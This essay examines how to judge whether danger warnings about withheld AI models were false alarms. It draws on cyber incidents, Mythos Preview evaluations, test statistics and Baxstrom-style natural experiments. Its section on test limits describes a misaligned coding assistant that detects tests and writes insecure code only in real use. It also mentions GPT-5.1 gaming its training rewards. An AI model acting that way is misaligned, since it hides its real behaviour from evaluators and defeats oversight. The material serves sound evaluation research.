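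The public knew which models were responsible five days after the victim, Hugging Face, came forward. Few investigations of ordinary cybercrime could go so well. Hugging Face is a technology company and could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI was running the models itself and published a statement, which a criminal using the same models would not have done.

The incident's implications for OpenAI's earlier verdicts are less clear. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical. The incident shows that OpenAI's models could do damage outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show what Sol could have done alone in ordinary use, because a stronger model took part and the safeguards were weaker than those customers would have faced.

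Some weeks earlier, according to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had discovered related misbehaviour by models in training, fixed the immediate faults and resumed training. So people had noticed a problem but had not worked out how serious it was.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Such accidents are useful evidence about hacking, where a model can do the harm itself through a network. They are much less likely to reveal a missed danger in biology, since a model that answers questions about viruses can't accidentally grow one.

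The law may not require developers to report such accidents. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the Hugging Face incident as an example. But the bill requires reports only for a short list of events, including ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happen outside "red-teaming [attacking a system to find its weaknesses] or other structured testing". Developers would therefore not have to report an accident during an evaluation, like the one the sponsors cited. The sponsors' draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew of the incident.

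### The attacks of autumn 2026

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It would be very hard to trace these attacks to a particular evaluator's mistake, even though the rise was announced publicly and looks like the kind of harm that should expose missed dangers.

Even noticing the rise took time. On 22 September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials were still saying that exploitation had not risen correspondingly. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the increase to September. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common before the total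 visibly rises. But the NCSC, whose job is to watch for such increases, told the public about this one around two months after it began.

Tracing is harder still. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which direct an AI model through the steps of an attack. The NCSC named six of these frameworks, which security professionals had originally built to test their own defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, which leave no record with the developer, or with access bought from illegal resellers, who hide the real customer. Johnson adds that hackers increasingly build new malicious software for each attack, so investigators can't recognise a group by its usual tools. Even with a complete record, investigators would have to judge how much of the damage was due to the model and how much to the framework or the person using it.

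Investigators may also be too busy to take a case, and a firm that turns away a victim will not find out which model the attacker used. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reported on 1 December that some firms couldn't keep up with the rise in attacks, which they blamed on AI, though not all firms agreed.

Even an attack that has been traced to a model may not show that the model's evaluator was wrong. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses involved were new and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC still credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability" because they are fast, cheap and exhaustive. These attacks would not disprove an evaluator's claim that the model couldn't find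 unknown flaws in hardened systems, but they might disprove a claim that releasing it would do no serious harm. The evaluator therefore needs to have recorded which claim it was making.

It may also be unclear what the attackers would have done without that model. If five open models are equally good at finding old flaws, each developer can argue, perhaps correctly, that the attacks would have happened anyway. Each decision to clear a model may then look harmless on its own, even though the five releases together have made crime much easier.

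For now, the attacks are easy to detect because the frameworks try so many things in quick succession. The NCSC warns that later attacks may be stealthier. People would then be less likely to notice the harm, and more missed dangers would stay hidden even as the harm grew.

### What a run of failures supports

Since harm is such an unreliable way to discover a missed danger, it matters how much a clean test result can show by itself. Suppose a model makes *n* independent attempts at a dangerous task and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

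(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 failures the success rate could still be as high as 1%, and after only 10 it could be as high as 26%.

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who could make 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether this matters depends on how easily the attacker can try again. A hacker often can, while someone working with a dangerous virus may have few chances. To bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 0.1%, the evaluator needs 3,000 failures with no successes. At, say, $100 per attempt, that would cost $300,000 for one task.

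Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* turns this reasoning into a formal test. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold, *p*₀, and starts by assuming that the model succeeds at least that often. The evaluator may conclude that the true rate is lower only if so few successes would be surprising from a model at the threshold. With a threshold of 1% and 300 attempts, a single success prevents that conclusion.

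Requiring no successes in 300 attempts protects against missed dangers, but it also produces false alarms. A model whose true success rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once and so not being cleared. With more attempts, the evaluator can allow a few successes, which makes such false alarms less likely.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also show how to reduce the number of attempts with a sequential test, in which the evaluator weighs the evidence after each attempt and stops as soon as it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average. Testing for many capabilities at once requires more attempts, because each extra test is another chance to clear something by luck. One standard correction divides the permitted 5% error among the tests. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, the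 evaluator then needs about 530 straight failures on each, up from 300. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few attempts to support the accompanying policy claims.

But even a perfectly run test of this kind covers only the setup that the evaluator used. If the model fails 300 times because it lacks a tool, all 300 failures have the same cause, and an attacker who supplies the tool may succeed at once. Barnett and Thiergart make the related point that a model's score on a standard set of questions predicts its score on similar questions, but real attacks don't come from a standard set.

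The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in 1% of tasks, tested or not, it would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 tests. Passing them all would therefore reduce the chance that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests and writes secure code only then, it passes as easily as an aligned one, and the chance stays at 50% however many tests the assistant passes.

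One response is to make the tests look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on real users' prompts before release. In these simulations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real traffic. An audit of the simulated answers would also have found "calculator hacking", a way GPT-5.1 gamed its training rewards, before that model's release. Outsiders can do something similar with public collections of conversations, but their predictions are weaker. Tasks that require tools are harder to simulate realistically.

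Simulated use is best at finding fairly common problems, since the 3/*n* rule applies to it too. If an evaluator checks 100,000 simulated conversations and finds no serious misbehaviour, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 cases in a billion real conversations.

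## Telling a false alarm from a warning that worked

In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000, because they stored years as two digits and would read "00" as 1900. Companies and governments repaired their software, little went wrong on the day, and some people decided afterwards that the effort had been an overreaction. This kind of mistake is called the preparedness paradox. When people act on a warning and avert the danger, the lack of damage makes the danger look smaller than it was. Some of the repairs may well have been unnecessary, but the quiet New Year couldn't show which, because a computer that didn't need repairing would also have kept working.

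A warning can also turn out false because people believed it. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city. They repent, and God spares them.

An evaluator can avoid Jonah's problem by making the warning conditional. "Criminals will use this model to attack hospitals next year" becomes false if the developer withholds the model. "Criminals would use this model to attack hospitals if the developer released it without safeguards" can stay true whatever the developer does. The second warning is the one worth scoring, but a year without attacks is very weak evidence about whether it was true.

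Programmers could test for the millennium bug directly by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program and seeing whether it failed. A developer can test a withheld model's capabilities in much the same way, but can't observe what criminals would do with the model without giving it to them.

### Four explanations of a quiet year

Suppose a developer withholds a model because an evaluator judged it dangerous, and a year passes without any harm that anyone connects with the model. There are at least four possible explanations:

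- There was no danger. The model couldn't do what the evaluator feared, or attackers already had something as good.
- The danger was real and the restriction contained it.
- Nobody tried. The people who might have misused the model were busy with other things or didn't know what it could do.
- Harm happened, but nobody noticed it or traced it to the model. An employee of one of the developer's chosen partners might have misused it quietly, for example.

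If nobody tried to misuse the model, the warning could still have been right or wrong. Attackers may merely have been slow, in which case the danger was real and the year passed without an attack only by luck. The warning was a false alarm if nobody would ever have tried, even with free access, because the model was then harmless in practice.

A developer can sometimes find evidence that separates these explanations. If a restriction is holding back real attackers, some of them should be trying to get past it, by applying for access under false names or stealing a partner's password. A log of such attempts is better evidence that the restriction is working than a lack of incidents alone. It isn't conclusive, since people also try to steal things that turn out to be useless to them.

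### How little quiet proves

Suppose we start with even odds that a warning was a false alarm. If there was no danger, a quiet year has a 99% chance (the other 1% allows for harm that people wrongly blame on the model). If the danger was real and the restriction contained it, a quiet year has a 95% chance, because restrictions sometimes leak. After a quiet year, the probability that the warning was a false alarm is

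0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51

A whole year of watching has moved us from 50% to 51%.

If the developer had instead released the model without restriction, a real danger would have been much less likely to stay quiet. With that chance at 30%, the probability of a false alarm after a quiet year is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.30) = 0.77

Each quiet year under restriction multiplies the odds that the alarm was false by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A quiet year after an unrestricted release multiplies them by 3.3. If the years are independent, it takes 29 quiet years under restriction to provide as much evidence as one quiet year after release.

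The 30% figure depends on people usually noticing the harm. If a real danger had only a 6% chance of coming to light even after release, like the one in the earlier example, the quiet year would again leave us at 51%. We therefore learn from release mainly about harms that people can see and trace.

A quiet period under restriction also does almost nothing to settle an argument over whether the warning was a false alarm. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure it was, while a worried colleague puts the chance at 10%. A quiet year under restriction would change each estimate by less than half a percentage point, whereas a quiet year after release would raise the worried colleague's estimate to 27%.

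A year with visible harm would be more informative. Under restriction, the chance of such a year is 1% if there was no danger and 5% if there was, so seeing one would cut the probability of a false alarm from 50% to 17%. But on these numbers, such a year happens only about 3% of the time.

The most useful cases are those where someone lifts a restriction for reasons unrelated to the danger. An American court decision in 1966 created nearly a thousand such cases at once.

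### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for assault. In 1961 a prison doctor certified him as insane, and the state moved him to Dannemora, a secure hospital run by the prison authorities. When his sentence ended that December, the state kept him there. In February 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional because New York had denied him a jury's review of whether he was mentally ill and a court hearing on whether he was too dangerous for an ordinary hospital, both of which it gave to others.

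The Court left open whether Baxstrom was dangerous. This made the ruling very useful for research, because patients left the secure hospitals without anyone deciding that they had become safer.

New York moved 967 patients from two secure hospitals, Dannemora and Matteawan, to 18 ordinary mental hospitals. The patients had been confined for an average of 14 years and were feared at their new hospitals. Monahan reports in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* that the new hospitals set up secure wards and had their staff learn judo.

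The sociologist Henry Steadman reports in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* that the patients caused much less trouble than expected. From the records of 246 patients, he estimated that only 20% assaulted anyone in about four and a half years. Of the 246, 121 spent some time in the community, for an average of nearly two and a half years, and courts convicted nine of them of a crime. Of all 967 patients, only 24 went back to a secure hospital (another of his accounts gives 26).

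Without the ruling, all this would have stayed hidden. Steadman wrote in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* that "the record of psychiatric overprediction is practically unblemished".

It is less clear whose predictions the transfer tested. Steadman (2000), in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, recalls that two psychiatrists had signed papers calling each patient mentally ill and dangerous. But in Baxstrom's own case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the psychiatrists who testified saw no reason he couldn't go to an ordinary hospital. Officials had decided to keep him at Dannemora before any hearing. At least some of the excess caution may have been the department's rather than the psychiatrists'. An AI evaluator could likewise be blamed for a restriction that the developer's executives chose.

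The 20% figure is also not obviously low. In the two years before the ruling, psychiatrists had approved 359 other patients for transfer from the same two hospitals, and only 6% of those had a recorded assault. The psychiatrists may have been able to tell more dangerous patients from less dangerous ones. But the men they approved were about ten years older on average, and more of the approved patients died during the follow-up, so age and death could explain much of the difference.

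### Did the experts warn about the right people?

Even if most warnings are false, the people experts warn about may still be more dangerous than the people they clear. To find out, researchers have to follow both groups.

Steadman and Joseph Cocozza did this with 256 defendants in New York who were unfit to stand trial. A new law required two psychiatrists to report whether each defendant was dangerous. Whether or not they were called dangerous, the defendants went first to secure hospitals, and many later returned to the community. Within the three-year follow-up, police arrested 13 of the 96 released defendants whom the psychiatrists had called dangerous (14%) for a violent crime, and 11 of the 70 released defendants whom they had called not dangerous (16%).

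The psychiatrists did no better on other measures. During their first stay in hospital, 42% of the "dangerous" group and 36% of the others assaulted someone, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups were too small to rule out modest predictive skill. The arrest figures are compatible with a true rate in the "dangerous" group anywhere from about 13 percentage points lower than in the other group to about 9 points higher. About 90 of the 256 defendants never reached the community during the study, so how they would have behaved there is unknown.

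Other courts overruled experts too. A 1971 ruling in Pennsylvania led to the release of 438 patients from Farview, a secure hospital. Thornberry and Jacoby found that 14% of them had hurt someone within four years. Monahan compares this with two studies, from Massachusetts and Maryland, that are more favorable to the experts.

| People studied | Later violent, among those judged dangerous | Later violent, among those judged safe |
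| --- | --- | --- |
| New York patients moved in 1966 | 20% | 6% (an older group) |
| Pennsylvania patients released after 1971 | 14% | No comparison group |
| New York defendants | 14% | 16% |
| Massachusetts offenders | 35% | 8% |
| Maryland offenders (any new offence) | 39–46% | 7% |

The studies counted different things as violence, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. In every row, researchers found no violence by most of the people experts had judged dangerous. In Massachusetts and Maryland, though, the people judged dangerous were several times as likely to offend as those judged safe. Steadman objects that the Massachusetts researchers didn't control for how long people had been free. Some of the "dangerous" group had about 13 months longer to offend.

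### Objections to the Baxstrom evidence

A man who was dangerous in 1952 could have become harmless by 1966, making a correct warning look like a false alarm. The men in the Baxstrom group were 48 on average when they were transferred, and Steadman found that the assaultive patients tended to be younger than the rest. The transfer is therefore good evidence that New York held people for too long, but weak evidence that it was wrong to confine them in the first place. Steadman also cautioned that the group was unlike the patients then entering secure hospitals. The defendants in his later study, who averaged about 30, are better evidence on whether the initial confinement was wrong.

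Most of the patients also went from one hospital to another, and half were still in hospital in 1970. Their good behaviour may partly show that a milder restriction was enough. The 121 patients released into the community are more informative, although hospital staff chose whom to release. They don't seem to have held back the violent patients, because those with a record of assaults were released almost as often as the others. Release depended more on whether someone outside had kept up an interest in the patient.

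The records are also incomplete. Monahan cites a survey of eight American cities in which victims reported 40% to 50% of violent crimes to the police. Police charged someone in 27% of reported robberies. If victims reported robberies about as often as other violent crimes, only about one robbery in eight led to a charge. Police also took some violent people to hospital instead of arresting them.

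This weakens the conclusion that few of the people judged dangerous were violent, but it affects the comparison between the New York defendants much less. If police miss the same share of crimes in both groups, both arrest rates are too low by the same proportion. The comparison would mislead if police had been sending mainly the "dangerous" defendants to hospital, where their violence wouldn't count as an arrest. Steadman and Cocozza also checked hospital records and found that 3% of the "dangerous" group and 2% of the others had returned to hospital because of a violent act.

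### The metal detector

A high share of false alarms doesn't make a warning system useless, as the psychiatrist Douglas Mossman (2000) argues in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*. His example is an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones. If 1,000 out of a million passengers are armed, the detector catches 999 of them but also sounds for 99,900 unarmed people, so 99% of its alarms are false.

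The detector would even make fewer mistakes if it were switched off. It would then classify 99.9% of passengers correctly, compared with only 90% when it is working. Most people still wouldn't want to fly from an airport that removed it for this reason.

The detector is useful because an alarm greatly changes the odds. About 1% of passengers who set it off are armed, compared with about one in 900,000 of those who don't. As far as anyone could tell, the psychiatrists' verdicts on the New York defendants didn't change the odds. To judge a warning system, we therefore need to know how often harm follows both when it sounds and when it doesn't.

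Mossman also reanalysed four long-term studies of violence prediction. He scored each by the chance that the experts would rate a violent person as more dangerous than a non-violent one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.67, so the experts had some skill overall. The Massachusetts study scored 0.76, but the study of New York defendants scored 0.48. The metal-detector argument can justify many false alarms, but only if the predictions are better than guessing.

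False alarms at an airport also do little harm. A guard looks in the bag, finds a belt buckle and lets the passenger through, whereas the Baxstrom patients waited 14 years for anyone to check. The harm done by AI restrictions varies too. A few extra safeguards may inconvenience some users, while withholding a model can deprive everyone of its benefits for as long as the restriction lasts. An evaluator who expects many false alarms therefore has good reason to prefer restrictions that are mild or easy to lift.

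### Comparing strict and lenient judges

A second way to find false alarms is to compare strict judges with lenient ones, which doesn't require a court to release everyone. If the court assigns defendants to judges at random, a strict judge and a lenient one see much the same mix of people. Some of the defendants the strict judge jails closely resemble defendants the lenient judge releases, and the behaviour of those released is on record.

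Suppose each judge sees 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 get into trouble. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 50 do. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases led to 40 extra cases of trouble:

(90 − 50) / (900 − 700) = 20%

Assuming the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, four out of five of the defendants they disagree about would have stayed out of trouble if released.

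We can also put limits on the strict judge's false alarms. Of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants, at least 90 would get into trouble if released, and at most 190 would, if that includes all 100 in jail. The strict judge's defendants should include about the same number. He released 50 such people, so between 40 and 140 are among the 300 he jailed. Between 160 and 260 of his 300 detentions were therefore false alarms. From his records alone, the number could have been anywhere from 0 to 300.

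*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes how, in 2018, Kleinberg and others used differences between bail judges to compare an algorithm with the judges. The method starts with the people whom lenient judges released, because their outcomes are known. The algorithm chooses the riskiest of them to jail until the total jailed matches a stricter judge's. In the example, it would have to jail another 200 of the lenient judge's 900. If those 200 included 60 of the 90 who got into trouble, only 30 would remain among the 700 still released, compared with the strict judge's 50. Kleinberg's team found that an algorithm could do better than some judges at preventing new crimes. Other researchers later applied the approach to the detention of immigrants.

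The method depends on several assumptions, which Chen and colleagues state formally:

- Chance decides who gets which judge, at least among defendants with similar files. If the court sends its hardest cases to its strictest judge, the comparison fails.
- The judges differ in how often they release similar people.
- The judge affects the recorded outcome only through the decision to release. A judge who also arranged close supervision for the people he released would break this assumption.
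- Every kind of defendant has some chance of release, which may not be true of murder suspects.

Even then, the 20% applies only to defendants on whom the judges disagree. It would hold for all defendants with similar files only if the hidden facts that make someone riskier were unrelated to how much the judges disagree about him. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real cases. It must be false in the example, because a 20% rate would mean 200 potential troublemakers among the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants, and there can be at most 190. When the assumption fails, they calculate a range instead of a single figure.

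### What these designs would need for AI models

To repeat the Baxstrom study with AI models, a court or legislature would have to lift all restrictions on a whole group of them for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were. If a developer lifts a restriction because it has decided that the model is safe after all, a year without incident tests that later judgment, not the original warning. Lifting only some restrictions would not be enough, because a model that moves from being withheld to heavily guarded public access is still restricted, like a patient who moves from Dannemora to an ordinary hospital.

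It would also have to come quickly. A year may change an AI model's situation as much as 14 years changed the patients, because defenders fix their software and attackers acquire other tools. A model that proves harmless when released in 2028 might have been very dangerous in 2026. Similar models released by rival developers offer a rougher comparison that may come sooner.

A bigger obstacle is that there are too few models to compare. Suppose 20% of the models judged dangerous would cause serious harm, compared with 10% of those judged safe. Researchers would need about 200 models in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, even if every case of harm came to light. Developers produce only a handful of leading models a year.

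The experiment also could not be undone. New York returned 24 patients to secure hospitals when the transfer went badly for them, but if a developer had to publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody could take back the copies.

The lenient-judge design would require several evaluators who differed in strictness, received models at random and had the power to decide on release. At present a developer's own team usually judges its models, so a team that issues many warnings might be strict or might have dangerous models. A public institute could assign models to evaluation teams at random, but it would still see too few models, and every team might restrict the most alarming ones, leaving no outcomes to compare. One team's decision to release a model could also change how dangerous another team's model is.

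The design looks more promising for decisions about who may use a restricted model. Anthropic, for example, vets the organisations that apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A developer with many applicants could assign the borderline ones to reviewers at random and record what happened after each approval. If lenient reviewers approved many more applicants than strict ones without any increase in misuse, the strict reviewers' extra refusals were probably false alarms. The developer would also have better records than a court, because it can see how people use the model. But it would learn nothing about applicants whom every reviewer refuses, or about criminals who never apply.

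## Danger claims about withheld AI models and how far they were tested

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and, in November 2019, the full model, which anyone could download and run without safeguards. By then two young computer scientists had built and posted their own copy.

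OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and nobody has since traced a serious wave of propaganda to GPT-2. The release was complete and irreversible, so it tested the claim of danger more directly than most such claims about AI have been tested. If the fear was that GPT-2 would do serious harm, it was probably a false alarm.

The full release of GPT-2 came after nine months of public warnings, so it doesn't quite show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. Some misuse, such as writing fake product reviews, would also have left little trace. OpenAI had described the staged release as an experiment in how to publish risky research, so delaying the full model may have been reasonable even if it was harmless. And GPT-2 was so weak that its harmlessness is almost no evidence about whether the models developers withhold today are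 dangerous.

### Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, and a model may be much better at finding flaws than at writing exploits, or the reverse.

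The most striking evidence came from a test of whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws, which Firefox's makers then fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more cases.

A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one run from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Anthropic graded the resulting crashes from 1 to 5, where 5 means the attacker takes full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

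Outsiders couldn't check most of the rest, because over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are short strings computed from the documents describing the flaws. It is practically impossible to write a second document with the same hash, so when Anthropic later publishes a description, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April. Anthropic promised to publish each description within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainer, so the details of a flaw reported on 7 April were due by 20 August. Until then, outsiders can't use the hash to check whether the flaw is real. Anthropic also had security contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

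Carlini and colleagues made a more limited claim of harm than many headlines suggested. They expect models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they worried that a careless release could give attackers the advantage before defenders have patched their software. Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, in which partners used the model to secure important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

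Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos Preview because it lacked computing power. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company was waiting until it had enough to serve more customers. If so, it might have restricted a harmless model too, and the restriction alone is weak evidence of how dangerous the company thought Mythos Preview was.

### Small models and the same flaws

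Within days, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of the work didn't need a restricted model. Fort had a commercial interest in this conclusion because he founded AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws, but he published the transcripts of his tests. He gave eight small, cheap models the flawed code behind Anthropic's best-known example, a 17-year-old vulnerability in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted the flaw, including the smallest, which costs $0.11 per million tokens.

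The models' results differed sharply on a subtler flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. One small model reconstructed the whole problem and proposed essentially the right fix, while another, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as robust.

Critics replied that Fort had made the task much easier. He had given the models the right piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the relevant code in a large program. Fort acknowledged this limit but answered that a well-designed system narrows down the search before the model sees the code, and that the comparison was therefore fairer than it looked.

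A reader suggested that showing the models the repaired FreeBSD code would be a better check. Fort gave six models the flawed and repaired versions three times each. Every model found the flaw in the original code every time, but only one reliably recognised that the repaired version was safe. Three reported a flaw in the repaired code on every run.

This matters because a model that reports flaws everywhere will also catch every real one. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and two models each catch all 10. If the first also raises false alarms on 20% of the sound functions, it produces about 2,000 false reports, and only one report in 200 points to a real flaw. If the second raises false alarms on 1%, it produces about 100 false reports, and one report in 11 points to a real flaw. Both models would have received full marks on Fort's original test, but the second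 would be much more useful to an attacker or defender.

Later tests did not rely on hand-picked code. In AISLE's *System Over Model*, the company's software searched a whole codebase and again detected the FreeBSD flaw, using models as small as the cheapest one in the first test. It also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, which is stronger evidence than finding a flaw that Anthropic had already announced. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent blogger, clearbluejar, ran AISLE's software on about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but among many false alarms. Someone who didn't already know about the flaw might not have tried again or picked out the right report.

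Another security company, Vidoc, used released models from the leading laboratories. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found it in none.

None of these replications reproduced the exploits. Fort's small models could discuss ways to attack FreeBSD, but none found the technique that Mythos Preview had used, and nobody ran the alternatives the models proposed. The replications therefore cast no doubt on the 181 Firefox exploits, but they do weaken the part of the harm claim that rests on finding flaws, since attackers may already have cheap tools for that.

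### Seven months ahead of trend

By June many people thought the warning had been exaggerated. OpenAI had publicly released GPT-5.5, which seemed about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and no catastrophe had followed. The research group Epoch AI compared the two models in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), using all the public evidence it could find.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, into one index and fitted a line to the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The best estimate is therefore that Mythos Preview was four months ahead of GPT-5.5, but the intervals overlap slightly, so the true gap could be small.

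The sceptics had some grounds for their reading of the scores. Some early comparisons used an unfinished, weaker version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received the later, stronger version in April. Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, because both scored near the maximum.

The 7 months also suggest how long a restriction could help. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 if we use the whole interval. After that, withholding the model would protect much less.

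The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The jump coincides with Mythos Preview's arrival, but also with the $100 million in credits and a similar programme at OpenAI. People who spend far more on looking for flaws will find more even with an older model.

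Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an older model the same budget and the same code. Anthropic's test on open-source projects comes closest, because each model had one run from each starting point. Mythos Preview still did far better. But the test scored models higher for turning a crash into control of the program, so its results reflect both finding flaws and exploiting them.

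Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was probably the hardest code to find new flaws in, because its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. It may have been no better, or those tools may have left almost nothing to find, but either way AI was already good at finding flaws in code before April.

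Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its usual break-in testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. It thought the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

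### The June withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group and Fable 5, the more guarded version, to the public. Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. In one set of simulated attacks it completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for the earlier model.

Three days later the American government overruled Anthropic's judgement that this arrangement was safe enough. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter received on 12 June ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not comply without disabling both models for everyone. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

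The letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that Amazon had told the administration about such a method and that the White House worried about Chinese access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order.

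The government lifted the export controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The government reversed the order within three weeks, after a review in which Anthropic worked with the government. The company may have closed a real hole in that time, so the reversal does not show that the order was a false alarm. For the same reason, later public use of Fable 5 is weak evidence about the danger on 12 June. Even if the hole was real, the order could have been excessive, because it also took the models away from defenders.

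Anyone who has a way around a model's safeguards can easily verify that it works, but publishing it would give it to attackers. Anthropic had the same problem with its unpatched flaws. When the evidence for a warning is dangerous to publish, outsiders may have to wait until the danger has passed to see it.

### What can stand in for a release

The claim that Mythos Preview could write exploits far better than earlier models has held up well. No one yet knows whether releasing it in April would have caused serious harm. Several later events offer indirect evidence, though none amounted to a release.

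A rival's release of a similar model can partly test a danger claim about a withheld one, much as a lenient judge's releases can show how a stricter judge's detainees might have behaved. GPT-5.5 provided such a test for Mythos Preview. The lack of a catastrophe by June is evidence against the idea that any model near this level would cause one within weeks. But GPT-5.5 was probably weaker at writing exploits, the skill that prompted the warning, and OpenAI runs it behind safeguards on its own servers. Two months is also a short time for a criminal group to learn a new tool, carry out attacks and get caught.

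Partners can try a withheld model on real systems, as Mozilla and the others did. These trials are a good test of capability, but they reveal little about how much harm a release would cause, because trusted partners don't behave like criminals. Partners also fix the flaws they find, so software would be better defended if Anthropic released Mythos Preview today than if it had done so in April. If little harm followed in the first year, that could be partly because of those fixes.

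The closest substitute for a full release is an open model that matches the withheld one, since attackers can use it without safeguards. If such a model did no serious harm, the original warning would look less justified. But the two models must match in the capabilities relevant to the warning. A model that equals Mythos Preview at finding known flaws but can't write exploits would not be a valid comparison, and an average over many benchmarks could hide the difference.

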